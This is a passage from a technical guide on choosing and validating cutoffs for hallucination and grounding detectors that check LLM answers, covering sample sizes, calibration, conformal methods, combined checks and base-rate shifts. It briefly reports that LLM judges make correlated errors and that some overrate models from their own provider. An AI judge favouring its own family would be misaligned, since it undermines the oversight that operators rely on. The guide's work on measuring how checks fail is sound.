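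The sample should also include answers that the detector fails to score. Sarmah and colleagues dropped 1,913 of the 9,616 answers in one experiment, about a fifth, because a scoring library returned no number for them. A live system has to pass or block every answer, so the operator should know how often the detector fails to return a score and how many of those unscored answers are bad.

Labellers should not see the risk score, and at least two people should label part of the sample independently so that the operator can measure how often they disagree. A language model can take over some of the labelling once the operator has compared its labels with human ones. Even a strong model needs that comparison, since GPT-5.4 produced 381 wrong flags and Claude Opus 4.7 produced 84 with the same prompt.

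Before anyone looks at the results, the operator randomly splits the labelled answers into a fitting sample and a test sample. Answers to the same question should go in the same sample. Otherwise the test sample will contain near-copies of the fitting answers, which makes the test too easy.

### How many answers to label

The number of bad answers in the sample limits how precisely the operator can measure the hit rate, and adding good answers doesn't help. Suppose the operator labels 200 random answers and finds 20 ungrounded ones, of which the check catches 17. The measured hit rate is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from 62% to 97%. If the operator instead labels 2,000 answers and the check catches 170 of 200 ungrounded ones, the measured hit rate is still 85%, but the interval narrows to between 79% and 90%.

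The false-alarm rate is easier to measure because good answers are plentiful. The smaller sample already contains 180, and 29 false alarms among them give an interval from 11% to 22%. All of these intervals are exact, meaning they are computed directly from the binomial distribution, as in *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning*, a guide for medical researchers.

To plan a sample, the operator can start from the width of interval that would be acceptable. *Training of Field-Workers for Rapid Assessment of Scabies Prevalence* uses a formula from the statistician Buderer. For an expected hit rate *H*, a margin of *w* on either side and a base rate *b*,

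$$n_{\text{bad}} = \frac{1.96^2\,H(1-H)}{w^2}, \qquad n_{\text{total}} = \frac{n_{\text{bad}}}{b}$$

Estimating a hit rate of about 85% to within 5 percentage points requires 196 bad answers. That means labelling 1,960 answers if 10% are bad, or 9,800 if 2% are. Exact intervals require somewhat more. For an expected hit rate of 90% and the same margin, the formula gives about 138 cases, while *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, guidance on tests for an inherited enzyme deficiency, lists 158.

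Large samples can therefore be less informative than they look. In *Examining the effect of evaluation sample size on the sensitivity and specificity*, a simulation of COVID-19 testing, a sample of 5,000 people at 1% prevalence included only about 50 who were infected. Labeling is also slow. Seo and colleagues needed about four minutes for each of their harder examples, and at that speed one person would need about 130 hours to label 1,960 answers.

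Sometimes the labellers find no bad answers. If the base rate is *b*, the chance of that in a sample of *n* is $(1-b)^n$, which drops to 5% when *nb* is about 3. So after *n* answers with no bad one, the base rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, which is known as the "rule of three". For example, a sample of 300 with no bad answers is compatible with a base rate of 1%, or 100 bad answers in every 10,000.

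The rule works for misses too. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes a detector that caught all 20 genuine hallucinations its developers found in 1,161 reviews of conference papers. With no misses in 20 cases, the true miss rate could still be about 15%.

### Oversampling and weighting back

Most answers in a random sample are good and have low scores, so an operator might prefer to label more of the high-scoring answers. This is valid as long as the operator weights the results back to the true proportions. Of the 10,000 answers in the running example, the operator might label 300 that score above 1 and 300 that score below 1.

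| Risk score | Answers in traffic | Labelled | Ungrounded among them | Answers each label stands for | Estimated ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 2,269 | 300 | 111 | 7.56 | 840 |
| Below 1 | 7,731 | 300 | 6 | 25.77 | 155 |

The raw counts overstate both rates, giving a hit rate of 95% (111 of 117) and a false-alarm rate of 39%. Weighting each labelled answer by the number of answers it represents in the traffic gives a hit rate of 84% (840 of about 995) and a false-alarm rate of 16%, which match the detector's true rates.

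Oversampling high scores gives a good estimate of precision, 37% with an interval from 32% to 43%. It helps much less with the hit rate, because the estimate of 155 misses comes from only six labelled answers, each representing 26. The uncertainty in that count of six alone would allow a hit rate from 72% to 94%. A plain random sample of 600 would estimate the hit rate about as well.

An operator who mainly wants to know the hit rate should instead put the extra labels just below the likely cutoff, where most of the misses are. The same 600 labels, split into 100 for scores above 1, 330 for scores between 0 and 1, and 170 for scores below 0, measure the hit rate about as precisely as 820 random ones.

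### Turning scores into probabilities

The cost rule is simplest on calibrated probabilities, and the fitting sample can convert raw scores into them. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve with two parameters:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+cx)}}$$

Here *x* is the risk score, and *a* and *c* are the values that bring the curve closest to the labels. For the invented detector at a 10% base rate, the right values are *c* = 2 and *a* = −4.2, which give a probability of 0.10 at a score of 1.0. The curve is exactly right when the two score distributions are normal and equally wide, but real scores may not follow it.

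Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability of being bad. It sorts the labelled answers by score and compares neighbouring groups. Wherever the lower-scoring group contains a larger share of bad answers, it merges the two and uses their combined share as the estimated probability. The resulting step function can follow any rising shape, but with few bad answers the steps reflect chance variation in the sample, so Platt scaling is safer for small samples. If the operator has oversampled some scores, both methods need the same weights as before.

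To check the result, the operator draws a calibration plot from answers not used in the fit. The plot groups answers by predicted probability and shows each group as a point, with the average prediction on the horizontal axis and the share of answers that are actually bad on the vertical axis. If the predictions are well calibrated, the points fall on the diagonal. A point above the diagonal means that answers in that group are bad more often than predicted.

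Calibration matters most near the cutoff. If answers with a predicted probability of 0.10 are actually bad 20% of the time, an operator who flags at 0.10 is acting as if a miss were only four times as bad as a false alarm. But small groups give imprecise estimates. Ten bad answers in a group of 100 are compatible with true rates from 5% to 18%.

*HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) calibrated its scores with Platt scaling for question answering and isotonic regression for summaries and dialogue. The average gap between predicted and actual rates was between 0.005 and 0.013. Those gaps are small, but the paper seems to have measured them on the same predictions it used to fit the calibration. Half of its test answers were also bad, so its estimated probabilities that an answer is bad would be too high for a system where one answer in ten is.

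### Choosing the cutoff

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the operator flags answers with a calibrated probability of 0.10 or above and looks up the matching risk score. Goswami and Kurra instead maximized F1 while keeping precision at 0.70 or more, which led to cutoffs between 0.38 and 0.42. Those cutoffs would suit an operator for whom a miss is about one and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

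A detector's scores can limit the choice of cutoff. Sarmah and colleagues found that scores from three common libraries cluster at a few values, especially 0 and 1, so a small change in the target can move the cutoff a long way. One of the libraries, DeepEval, gives high scores to well-supported answers. The minimum DeepEval score they found that let 95% of the good answers pass was 0, which lets every answer pass.

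A modest sample is often enough to choose a sensible cutoff, but not to show that the detector works well. Finding 20 ungrounded answers among 200 puts the base rate between 6% and 15%. If the operator knew the invented detector's score distributions, the cutoff would be 1.26 for a 6% base rate and 0.77 for 15%, and either would raise the total loss from errors by only about 5%. But the same sample would leave the hit rate anywhere from 62% to 97%.

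### Conformal cutoffs

An operator can also choose a cutoff that limits the miss rate without modelling the scores at all. Conformal prediction, a family of methods based on ranks, does this with a sample of known ungrounded answers. To limit misses to a share α, the operator sorts the risk scores of *n* such answers and takes the score at position *k* from the bottom, where

$$k = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

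With 200 ungrounded answers and a limit of 5%, *k* is 10, so the tenth-lowest score becomes the cutoff. A new ungrounded answer from the same source is equally likely to land in any of the 201 positions among the old ones. Ten of those positions are below the cutoff, so the chance of a miss is 10/201, just under 5%. With fewer than 19 ungrounded answers, *k* is 0, and the method can guarantee the limit only by flagging every answer.

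The 5% is an average over possible samples. For any one sample of 200, the true miss rate will usually lie between about 2% and 8%. The argument fails if new ungrounded answers score differently from the old ones.

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) likewise sets a minimum hit rate by calibrating only on hallucinated answers. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) instead calibrates on cases without hallucinations, which limits false alarms. If the detector discriminates too poorly, no cutoff can meet both limits. When scores for good and hallucinated answers are normally distributed with equal spread, keeping both error rates at 5% requires a d-prime of 3.3. The invented detector has a d-prime of 2, so limiting its misses to 5% means flagging 36% of good answers.

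Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested this on detectors based on embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. The risk score averaged three measures: the distance between the answer and the nearest source document, a score from an entailment model, and the share of the answer's words with no close match in the sources. Sinha set a conformal cutoff on each of four datasets, aiming to catch 95% of hallucinations.

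| Dataset | Where the hallucinations came from | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, told to write wrong answers | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Several models in ordinary use | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 biographies | 96.5% | 50% |

The hit rate came close to the target every time, as expected from the theory. On HaluEval, the check did this by flagging every answer. Hallucinated answers had an average risk score of 0.33 (standard deviation 0.14) and good ones 0.30 (standard deviation 0.12), so the d-prime was only about 0.2. Even with the target lowered to 80%, the false-alarm rate was 90%.

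Sinha also asked GPT-4o-mini to judge HaluEval answers, without a conformal guarantee. It wrongly flagged 7% of good answers and caught only 67% of the hallucinations. With the running example's base rate and relative harm of misses and false alarms, those error rates would do as much harm as 3,600 false alarms. The conformal check would do as much harm as about 9,500 false alarms, which is worse than the 9,000 from running no check.

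Some of the figures are less certain because they rest on few good examples. The RAGTruth result comes from 65 good answers, which gives an interval from 77% to 95%. WikiBio is 92% hallucinated, so it has only about 19 good texts. Sinha also describes HaluEval's errors as real, in contrast to the swapped answers. But for *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) instructed ChatGPT to write the wrong answers for these tasks and then kept the most plausible ones. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, separate natural errors from elicited and synthetic ones for this reason, and by that standard only RAGTruth and WikiBio contain natural errors.

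The datasets still show why artificial errors are a poor basis for a cutoff. The conformal cutoff on the swapped answers was 0.474. If HaluEval's scores are roughly normal, that cutoff would catch about 16% of its hallucinations, although the operator would believe it caught 95%.

Artificial errors can also contain giveaways. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found that a simple measure of word similarity reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. On a sample of RAGTruth, all 22 of the detectors they tested scored between 0.43 and 0.57, which is about chance. The low RAGTruth scores reflect the study's setup more than the task, since the study had only 400 answers for training and Rathmayr and colleagues' probe reached 0.894 on the same benchmark.

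*HalluPeer* provides the best evidence for using artificial errors. It trained its detector entirely on them, and the detector caught all 20 genuine cases. However, the detector also flagged 22% of the sound reviews, or roughly 250 false alarms. Artificial errors can evidently teach a detector what to look for, but the operator needs genuine ones to find out how the detector will perform at a given cutoff.

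### Label errors and answers that nobody can check

Even careful labellers make mistakes, and when bad answers are rare, a few mistakes badly distort the measured hit rate. Suppose labellers get 5% of each kind of answer wrong. Out of 10,000 answers, they correctly mark 950 of the 1,000 ungrounded ones but also mark 450 of the 9,000 grounded ones as ungrounded. A perfect detector would then appear to catch only 950 of the 1,400 answers labelled ungrounded, or 68%.

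The invented detector would appear to catch 62% instead of 84%. An operator who lowered the cutoff until the measured rate reached 84% would end up at about −0.1, which flags more than half of all good answers. The remedy that takes the least work is to have a second person recheck every answer marked ungrounded, which covers most of the damaging mistakes without relabelling everything.

Errors on this scale are realistic. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 examples from 14 published benchmarks and found 6.7% mislabelled and another 9.1% ambiguous. After they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous examples, the MiniCheck detector fell from second place to fifth among nine.

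*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) had two new judges relabel 100 summaries on which two language models and a benchmark's labels did not all agree. The original labels marked 39 as hallucinated, while the judges settled on 73. If the benchmark's other disputed summaries followed the same pattern, its base rate would rise from 18% to about 24%. The judges could see the models' reasons, which may have swayed them, yet they still agreed with each other only 83% of the time at first. For the invented detector, a rise of that size in the base rate would lower the best cutoff by only about 0.15. Disagreement of this kind therefore affects the choice of cutoff less than it affects any claim about how many bad answers the check catches.

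Some answers have no correct label. For example, a fee schedule doesn't support the sentence "Happy to help with that", but the sentence makes no claim about fees that could be wrong. Seo and colleagues removed about 42% of their initial examples because a language model classified the statement as ambiguous or unverifiable, such as "This is not considered overpopulation" with no indication of what "this" means.

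Researchers can discard such cases, but a live check has to handle them. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 answers are small talk and the invented detector scores them like ungrounded answers. A cutoff of 1.0 would flag about 420 of them, and any cutoff high enough to let most of them through would also let most ungrounded answers through. The operator should identify small talk some other way, let it skip the check, and leave it out of the error rates.

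### Freezing the cutoff and testing it once

The cutoff that performs best in the fitting sample does so partly by luck, so its error rates there are usually lower than they would be on new data. Sarmah and colleagues reduce this problem with five-fold cross-validation, repeatedly choosing a cutoff on four-fifths of the data and checking it on the remaining fifth. This makes good use of scarce labels while the operator is still comparing methods, but it doesn't replace a final test on answers that weren't used to choose the method or the cutoff.

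Before opening the test sample, the operator records the detector's version, the definition of a bad answer, the cutoff and the result that would be good enough. A reasonable standard is that the lower end of the interval for the hit rate is above 75%. A detector with 170 hits out of 200 passes because its interval starts at 79%, but one with 17 out of 20 fails, even though its measured rate is also 85%.

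If the check fails, the operator can label more answers, change the cutoff or look for a better detector. A new cutoff needs to be tested on newly labelled answers, because adjusting it until it passes on the old test answers would fit it to those answers.

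## Combining checks and choosing among several actions

A live system rarely acts on a single score. Bedrock blocks an answer if either its grounding score or its relevance score is too low, and a claim-by-claim detector may flag a whole answer because of one sentence. The hit rate and false-alarm rate of such a rule can be far from those of the checks it combines.

### Two checks on one answer

Suppose two checks each wrongly flag 5% of good answers, and their errors are independent. A good answer passes both checks 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so a system that blocks when either check fires blocks 9.75% of good answers. A system that blocks only when both fire blocks 0.25%. If each check catches 80% of bad answers, blocking when either fires catches 96% of them, and blocking only when both fire catches 64%.

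Both rules lose information because they reduce each score to a yes or no before combining the results. The next table uses two copies of the invented detector, with scores that are independent among grounded answers and among ungrounded ones. As before, 1,000 of 10,000 answers are ungrounded, and a miss counts as much as nine false alarms.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
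| One detector, cutoff 1.0 | 159 | 1,428 | 2,856 |
| Flag if either score reaches 1.0 | 25 | 2,629 | 2,856 |
| Flag if either score reaches 1.5 | 95 | 1,162 | 2,019 |
| Flag if the average score reaches 1.0 | 79 | 708 | 1,416 |

Adding the second detector without changing either cutoff does not reduce the loss, because each miss it prevents comes with nine more false alarms. Raising both cutoffs to 1.5 reduces the loss by 29%, and averaging the scores reduces it by 50%.

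A plain average works here because the two detectors are equally good and use the same scale. With real detectors, the operator can fit a logistic regression to both scores on the labelled fitting sample. The regression gives one calibrated probability, and the operator can apply the usual cutoff of 0.10 to it.

### When the checks make the same mistakes

If two checks each err at a rate *e* and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both err on the same answer is

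$$e^2 + \rho\,e(1-e)$$

If two checks each have a false-alarm rate of 5% and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both wrongly flag the same good answer 2.6% of the time, about ten times as often as if they were independent. Blocking an answer when either check flags it then stops 7.4% of good answers, compared with 9.75% under independence. However, the correlation also lets more bad answers past both checks. If each check misses 20% of bad answers, both miss the same bad answer 12% of the time at this correlation, compared with 4% under independence.

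Correlations of this size are common among language models used as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on a task closer to grounding, checking whether one text follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Kohli estimates the equivalent number of independent judges as $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$, where *k* is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation, which gives 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine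 agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which human annotators disagreed most and took the majority label as correct, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings. The panel still had no useful advantage over its best member, leading by 0.2 percentage points on one dataset and trailing by 6.5 and 2.5 on the other two.

A second check of a different kind shares fewer errors with the first. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and small open-weight ones, but the small judges were right only about two-thirds of the time. On one dataset, a majority vote of six frontier models and five small judges was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the GPT, Claude and Grok trio. On a harder dataset, the larger group was right 71.3% of the time, against 68.0% for the trio.

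The check can also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges pass a wrong answer when they would have given the same one, and that some judges significantly overrate models from their own provider. Comparing the answer against source passages, as a grounding judge does, may reduce the problem. An operator who checks one model's answers with a model from the same family should still measure the hit rate on that pair.

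If two checks each wrongly flag 5% of good answers, blocking every answer that either check flags will stop between 5% and 10% of good answers, however correlated the checks are. If that range is too wide to be useful, the operator can run the combined rule on the labelled answers and count its errors as if it were one detector.

### Claims and chunks

A detector that scores claims separately is in effect many checks on one answer. If it wrongly flags 2% of supported claims, and flags an answer when any claim is flagged, it wrongly flags 18% of fully grounded answers with ten claims:

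$$1 - 0.98^{10} = 0.183$$

The rate is 6% for answers with three claims and 45% for answers with thirty. To keep the answer-level rate at 5% for ten-claim answers, the operator would have to lower the per-claim rate to about 0.5%. For a claim detector as good as the invented one, that would cut the share of unsupported claims caught from 48% to about 28%.

Errors on claims in the same answer are probably correlated, since an unusual table or a clumsy style can cause a detector to misjudge every sentence. Suppose all the false flags fall in one-fifth of answers, where each claim has a 10% chance of being falsely flagged. The average per claim is still 2%, but only 13% of ten-claim answers are wrongly flagged. Instead of guessing, an operator can measure the false-alarm rate separately for short and long answers, and can give long answers a higher cutoff. Another option is to delete or mark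 only the flagged sentence, so the user still gets the other nine claims.

Bedrock's relevance check uses the opposite rule. It processes an answer in chunks, and according to AWS, one relevant chunk makes the whole answer relevant. The difference makes sense because one unsupported claim is enough to make an answer ungrounded, but a customer who asks about the monthly fee has an answer as soon as one passage gives it.

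A longer answer therefore has more chances to be falsely flagged by the hallucination check if it is grounded, and more chances to pass the relevance check if it is irrelevant. If the relevance check mistakes an irrelevant chunk for a relevant one 10% of the time, and these mistakes are independent, an irrelevant answer of five chunks passes 41% of the time.

The rule also causes trouble when the system streams an answer to the user. Any later chunk might still be relevant, so the check can't mark the answer irrelevant until the last chunk arrives. AWS warns that the user may already have received the whole irrelevant answer by then. For the relevance cutoff to block an answer, the operator has to hold the answer back until it is complete.

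### Separate cutoffs for grounding and relevance

In the earlier bank example, a wrong fee does 10 units of harm, an irrelevant answer 1.5 and a refusal 1, so the cutoffs are a 10% chance of being ungrounded and a 67% chance of being irrelevant. The base rates will also differ, so the same raw-score cutoff would be wrong for at least one detector even if both had identical score distributions.

Two separate cutoffs are still an approximation. An answer with an 8% chance of being ungrounded and a 50% chance of being irrelevant stays below both cutoffs. But if the two harms add up, passing it causes an expected 1.55 units of harm (0.08 × 10 + 0.5 × 1.5), more than the 1 unit from a refusal. An operator with calibrated probabilities for both problems can add the expected harms and block the answer when the total exceeds the harm of a refusal.

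Refusals and clarifying questions further complicate relevance checks. "Which card do you mean?" may be the best possible reply to a question about card fees, but it may get a low relevance score because it doesn't answer the question. It can also get a lower grounding score, because Bedrock's default tier penalises conversational phrasing that the source doesn't contain. Zimmerman, Tredup and colleagues (2024), in *Two-tiered Encoder-based Hallucination Detection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Wild*, worked with customer-service conversations from four large brands and criticised existing detectors for not handling questions and small talk.

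Suppose 10,000 answers include 200 irrelevant ones and 400 proper refusals or clarifying questions, and the detector gives both groups the same scores. Even if it flags nothing else, only a third of its flags are right. Blocking requires 67%, so no cutoff would justify it. The operator has to recognise refusals and clarifying questions by other means and exempt them from the relevance check.

### Relevance cutoffs at TREC

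Researchers on document filtering faced the same problem in the 1990s. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held a filtering evaluation in which a system served a user with a lasting interest. The system had to accept or reject each document as it arrived, so ranking the documents did not help. NIST's *Overview* of the 1995 round describes three utility functions, one meant to favour high precision, one high recall and one a balance of the two.

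By 2002 the main utility gave 2 points for each relevant document retrieved and subtracted 1 for each irrelevant one. A document with probability *p* of being relevant is then worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) on average, so *The TREC 2002 Filtering Track Report* (Robertson and Soboroff, 2002) gives the rule as retrieving when *p* is above 0.33. This means rejecting a document that is at least 67% likely to be irrelevant, the same cutoff that the bank's costs gave for answers.

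Robertson (2002), in *Threshold setting and performance optimization in adaptive filtering*, compared runs of one system on the same medical topics and found that tuning for the wrong measure greatly reduced utility. A run tuned for precision, with a target of 50 documents per topic, had an average utility of −6.3, worse than retrieving nothing, while a run tuned for utility reached 9.7.

Robertson's system converted scores to probabilities with a logistic curve like the one in Platt scaling, then corrected the curve as users judged the retrieved documents. It adjusted only the intercept, because all the judged documents had high scores and a slope estimated from one end of the range would have been unreliable.

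Robertson observes that users soon notice a cutoff that lets too much through, but a user who receives nothing for a month can't tell whether the cutoff is too strict or nothing relevant has appeared. The system therefore started with a lenient cutoff, such as a probability of 0.10, and raised it through 0.15 and 0.23 to 0.33 as it found relevant documents. It accepted some poor documents early on to get judgements it could learn from.

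Adjusting the threshold from feedback did help. In abstracts collected in NIST's *Proceedings* for the 2001 round, Tom Ault and Yiming Yang report that it found a 37–39% larger share of the relevant documents than a fixed threshold did, and improved precision by up to 9%. In 1998, a baseline that retrieved nothing had beaten the adaptive systems on the stricter of two utilities. By 2002, most adaptive systems beat that baseline, and Robertson and Soboroff found that they did about as well as systems that had started with far more judged documents.

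The feedback was also biased, because users judged only what the system had retrieved. Yi Zhang and James Callan modelled this bias when they set their thresholds, and Avi Arampatzis estimated the score distributions without using judgements. A check that blocks answers biases feedback in the same way. Users can complain about bad answers that get through, but they never see the good answers it blocks, so complaints alone will push the cutoff towards blocking more.

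### Passing, warning or blocking

A warning is a useful third choice when an answer is too doubtful to pass silently and too likely to be right to block. Suppose the costs, in units of one false alarm, are these:

| Action | Answer is grounded | Answer is ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | 9 |
| Warn | 0.2 | 3 |
| Block | 1 | 0 |

For an answer with probability *p* of being ungrounded, passing costs 9*p* on average, warning costs 0.2(1 − *p*) + 3*p*, and blocking costs 1 − *p*. Warning becomes cheaper than passing at

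$$p = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 9 - 3} \approx 0.03$$

and blocking becomes cheaper than warning at

$$p = \frac{1 - 0.2}{1 - 0.2 + 3} \approx 0.21$$

The single cutoff of 0.10 lies between them. On the invented detector at a 10% base rate, the system warns when the risk score reaches 0.40 and blocks when it reaches 1.44.

| Action | Grounded | Ungrounded | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 5,892 | 55 | 491 |
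| Warn | 2,431 | 232 | 1,183 |
| Block | 677 | 713 | 677 |

The total is about 2,350, 18% less than the 2,856 from the best single cutoff. The system now blocks fewer than half as many good answers and passes a third as many bad ones without comment.

These savings depend on users taking the warnings seriously. If a warned user still suffered 6 units of harm from an ungrounded answer instead of 3, warning would be the best choice only when the probability that the answer is ungrounded is between 0.06 and 0.12. At 7.2 units or more, it would never be the best choice. Users may learn to ignore the warnings here, because only one in eleven is attached to an ungrounded answer.

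The method also works for other actions, such as having the model rewrite the answer. Each action's average cost is a straight line in the probability *p*, and the operator picks the action with the lowest average cost at the answer's *p*.

### A cheap check before a costly one

An operator can save money by running a cheap check on every answer and a better, slower one only on the answers the first one flags. Since the second check can't catch an ungrounded answer that the first one missed, the first cutoff should be low enough that few ungrounded answers pass. With the invented detector as the first check and a cutoff of 0, 977 of the 1,000 ungrounded answers go on to the second check, along with 4,500 grounded ones. The second check processes about 5,500 answers instead of 10,000, but the first check misses 23 ungrounded ones.

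The second check also receives a different mix of answers. Of those that reach it, 18% are ungrounded instead of 10%, and the grounded ones are those the first check flagged. The operator should therefore choose the second cutoff using labelled answers that reached the second check. The same applies if a person does the second check.

HaluGate, a pipeline from vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, first uses a small classifier to identify prompts whose answers will need fact-checking. This takes about 12 milliseconds and would select a question about Einstein's birth date but not a request for a poem. If the answer needs checking and the system has source material, a second model marks unsupported words in the answer. A third, an entailment model, compares each marked passage with the source and removes the flag if the source supports the passage. The operator can then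 block the answer, insert a warning, attach a machine-readable header or only log the result. Users see a warning from the header only if the application that receives it displays one.

The prompt classifier was right on 96.4% of validation examples, but the word-level detector is much weaker. vLLM reports that the detector misses nearly half of hallucinations on its own and that a third of its flags are wrong. The entailment model can remove some of those wrong flags, but it can't find hallucinations the detector missed, so the full pipeline misses at least as many. vLLM gives no error rates for the three stages together.

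The default confidence thresholds are 0.6 for the prompt classifier, 0.8 for the detector and 0.9 for the entailment model. If the prompt classifier's score is a calibrated probability, 0.6 is hard to justify. In the running example, checking an answer to a factual question saves 0.61 units on average, while checking a poem loses 0.16 to false alarms. Ignoring computing time, the check is therefore worthwhile whenever the prompt is at least 21% likely to need it.

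vLLM also overstates what the first stage saves. It says that about 35% of queries need no fact-checking and that skipping them makes the pipeline 72.2% more efficient, but skipping 35% of the checks can't save more than 35% of the checking time. For a source of 4,000 tokens (word-pieces), where detection takes about 125 milliseconds, the average falls to 93 once the classifier's own 12 are included, a saving of about 25%. For 16,000 tokens, it is about 32%.

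## When ungrounded answers become rarer or more common

Every cutoff so far for the invented detector is based on 10% of answers being ungrounded. That share can change even if nobody modifies the detector.

Suppose the bank's search step finds the right passages for 91% of questions. For those questions, 5% of the model's answers are ungrounded. When the search fails, the model often falls back on what it learned in training, and 60% of its answers are ungrounded. Together these give the base rate of 10%. If a fault in the search index raises the search failure rate to 45%, the base rate rises to 30%. If the bank instead buys a better model that writes a fifth as many ungrounded answers in both situations, the base rate falls to 2%. New documents and harder questions can also change the base rate, for example when the bank launches a card and customers ask about terms that the fee schedule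 doesn't cover yet.

A change like this is a base-rate shift if grounded answers keep the same distribution of risk scores and so do ungrounded answers. Only the mix of the two changes. (If the scores themselves change, the operator has a different problem, which the arithmetic below does not solve.)

### What public leaderboards show

Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, runs a leaderboard that shows how much hallucination rates depend on the documents. Each model summarizes the same private set of articles, and Vectara's own detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with its article. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. In late 2025, Vectara replaced the original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens. About half of the new articles are complex texts, such as a chip's reference manual.

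Hallucination rates were much higher on the new set than on the old one, and they rose with article length and complexity. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a far more capable model, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Newer models have since replaced these, but the ranking is still evidence that a stronger model doesn't necessarily lower the base rate.

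These rates are the shares of summaries that a detector flagged. They include false alarms and leave out misses, so they can differ greatly from the true rates. At a cutoff of 1.0, the invented detector flags 17% of answers when 2% are ungrounded and 36% when 30% are, so a fifteenfold rise in the base rate only about doubles the share flagged. The leaderboard also leaves out articles that a model declined to summarize, which could lower the rate for a model that refuses the difficult ones.

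*EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), which uses a different detector and different tasks, lists rates for twelve models, from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5 72B. An operator can conclude from such lists that base rates of a few percent and of 20% are both realistic, but can't determine which applies to the bank's assistant.

### The old cutoff at 2% and at 30%

The next table uses the same invented detector and varies only the share of ungrounded answers. It shows weighted error totals per 10,000 answers, where a false alarm counts as one and a miss still counts as nine.

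| Ungrounded | Cost with no check | Cost at the old cutoff, 1.0 | Precision at 1.0 | Best cutoff | Cost at the best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,800 | 1,840 | 10% | 1.85 | 1,108 |
| 5% | 4,500 | 2,221 | 22% | 1.37 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 2,856 | 37% | 1.00 | 2,856 |
| 20% | 18,000 | 4,125 | 57% | 0.59 | 3,648 |
| 30% | 27,000 | 5,394 | 69% | 0.33 | 3,876 |

When 2% of answers are ungrounded, the old cutoff still catches 84% of them, but that is now only 168 answers, and the check also blocks 1,555 good ones. The bank would do slightly better to switch the check off, and much better to raise the cutoff to 1.85, which catches 112 ungrounded answers and blocks 317 good ones.

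Even with that change, the bank's customers are better protected than they were before the base rate fell, though a compliance officer may object that the hit rate drops from 84% to 56%. When 10% of answers were ungrounded and the cutoff was 1.0, about 2.1% of the answers that reached customers were ungrounded. With a base rate of 2% and a cutoff of 1.85, the figure is 0.9%.

When 30% of answers are ungrounded, the old cutoff is too lax and lets 476 of them through, which is 7.5% of what customers see. Lowering the cutoff to 0.33 reduces the misses to 141 but produces 2,608 false alarms. The system then blocks 55% of all its answers, which makes the assistant of little use, so the lower cutoff mainly limits the damage while someone repairs the search index. A cutoff of 0.33 may also be too low. If thousands of refused customers phone the call centre, the queue grows and each refusal does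 more harm than it did when the bank estimated the cost ratio.

Smaller shifts matter much less. If the base rate halves to 5% or doubles to 20%, leaving the cutoff at 1.0 raises the cost by only 11% or 13% over the minimum. So an operator doesn't need to chase every fluctuation, and a rough estimate of the new base rate is enough to recover most of the loss. (Getting that estimate from live traffic is a separate task.)

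How far the cutoff has to move depends on the detector. From the formula for the cutoff, a change in base rate from *b* to *b′* moves it by

$$\frac{1}{d'} \ln \frac{(1-b')/b'}{(1-b)/b}$$

When the share of ungrounded answers falls from 10% to 2%, the cutoff for the invented detector moves by 0.85. For a detector with a d-prime of 1, it moves by 1.69, because a weaker detector's score has to be more extreme to outweigh the lower base rate.

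### Tests that do worse than the base rate

Psychologists faced this problem long before grounding checks existed. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. If 95% of patients do not have a disorder, a clinician who always answers "no" is right 95% of the time.

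*Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* (Vrieze, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives real results for the F scale, a part of the MMPI personality questionnaire that psychologists use to detect people who exaggerate their symptoms. When 45% of the people tested belonged to the group the scale was meant to find, a cutoff of 90 classified 82% of people correctly, compared with 55% for always answering "no". When only 16% belonged to that group, the same cutoff classified 74% correctly, compared with 84% for always answering "no". Raising the cutoff to 100 increased the scale's accuracy to 84%, the same as always answering "no".

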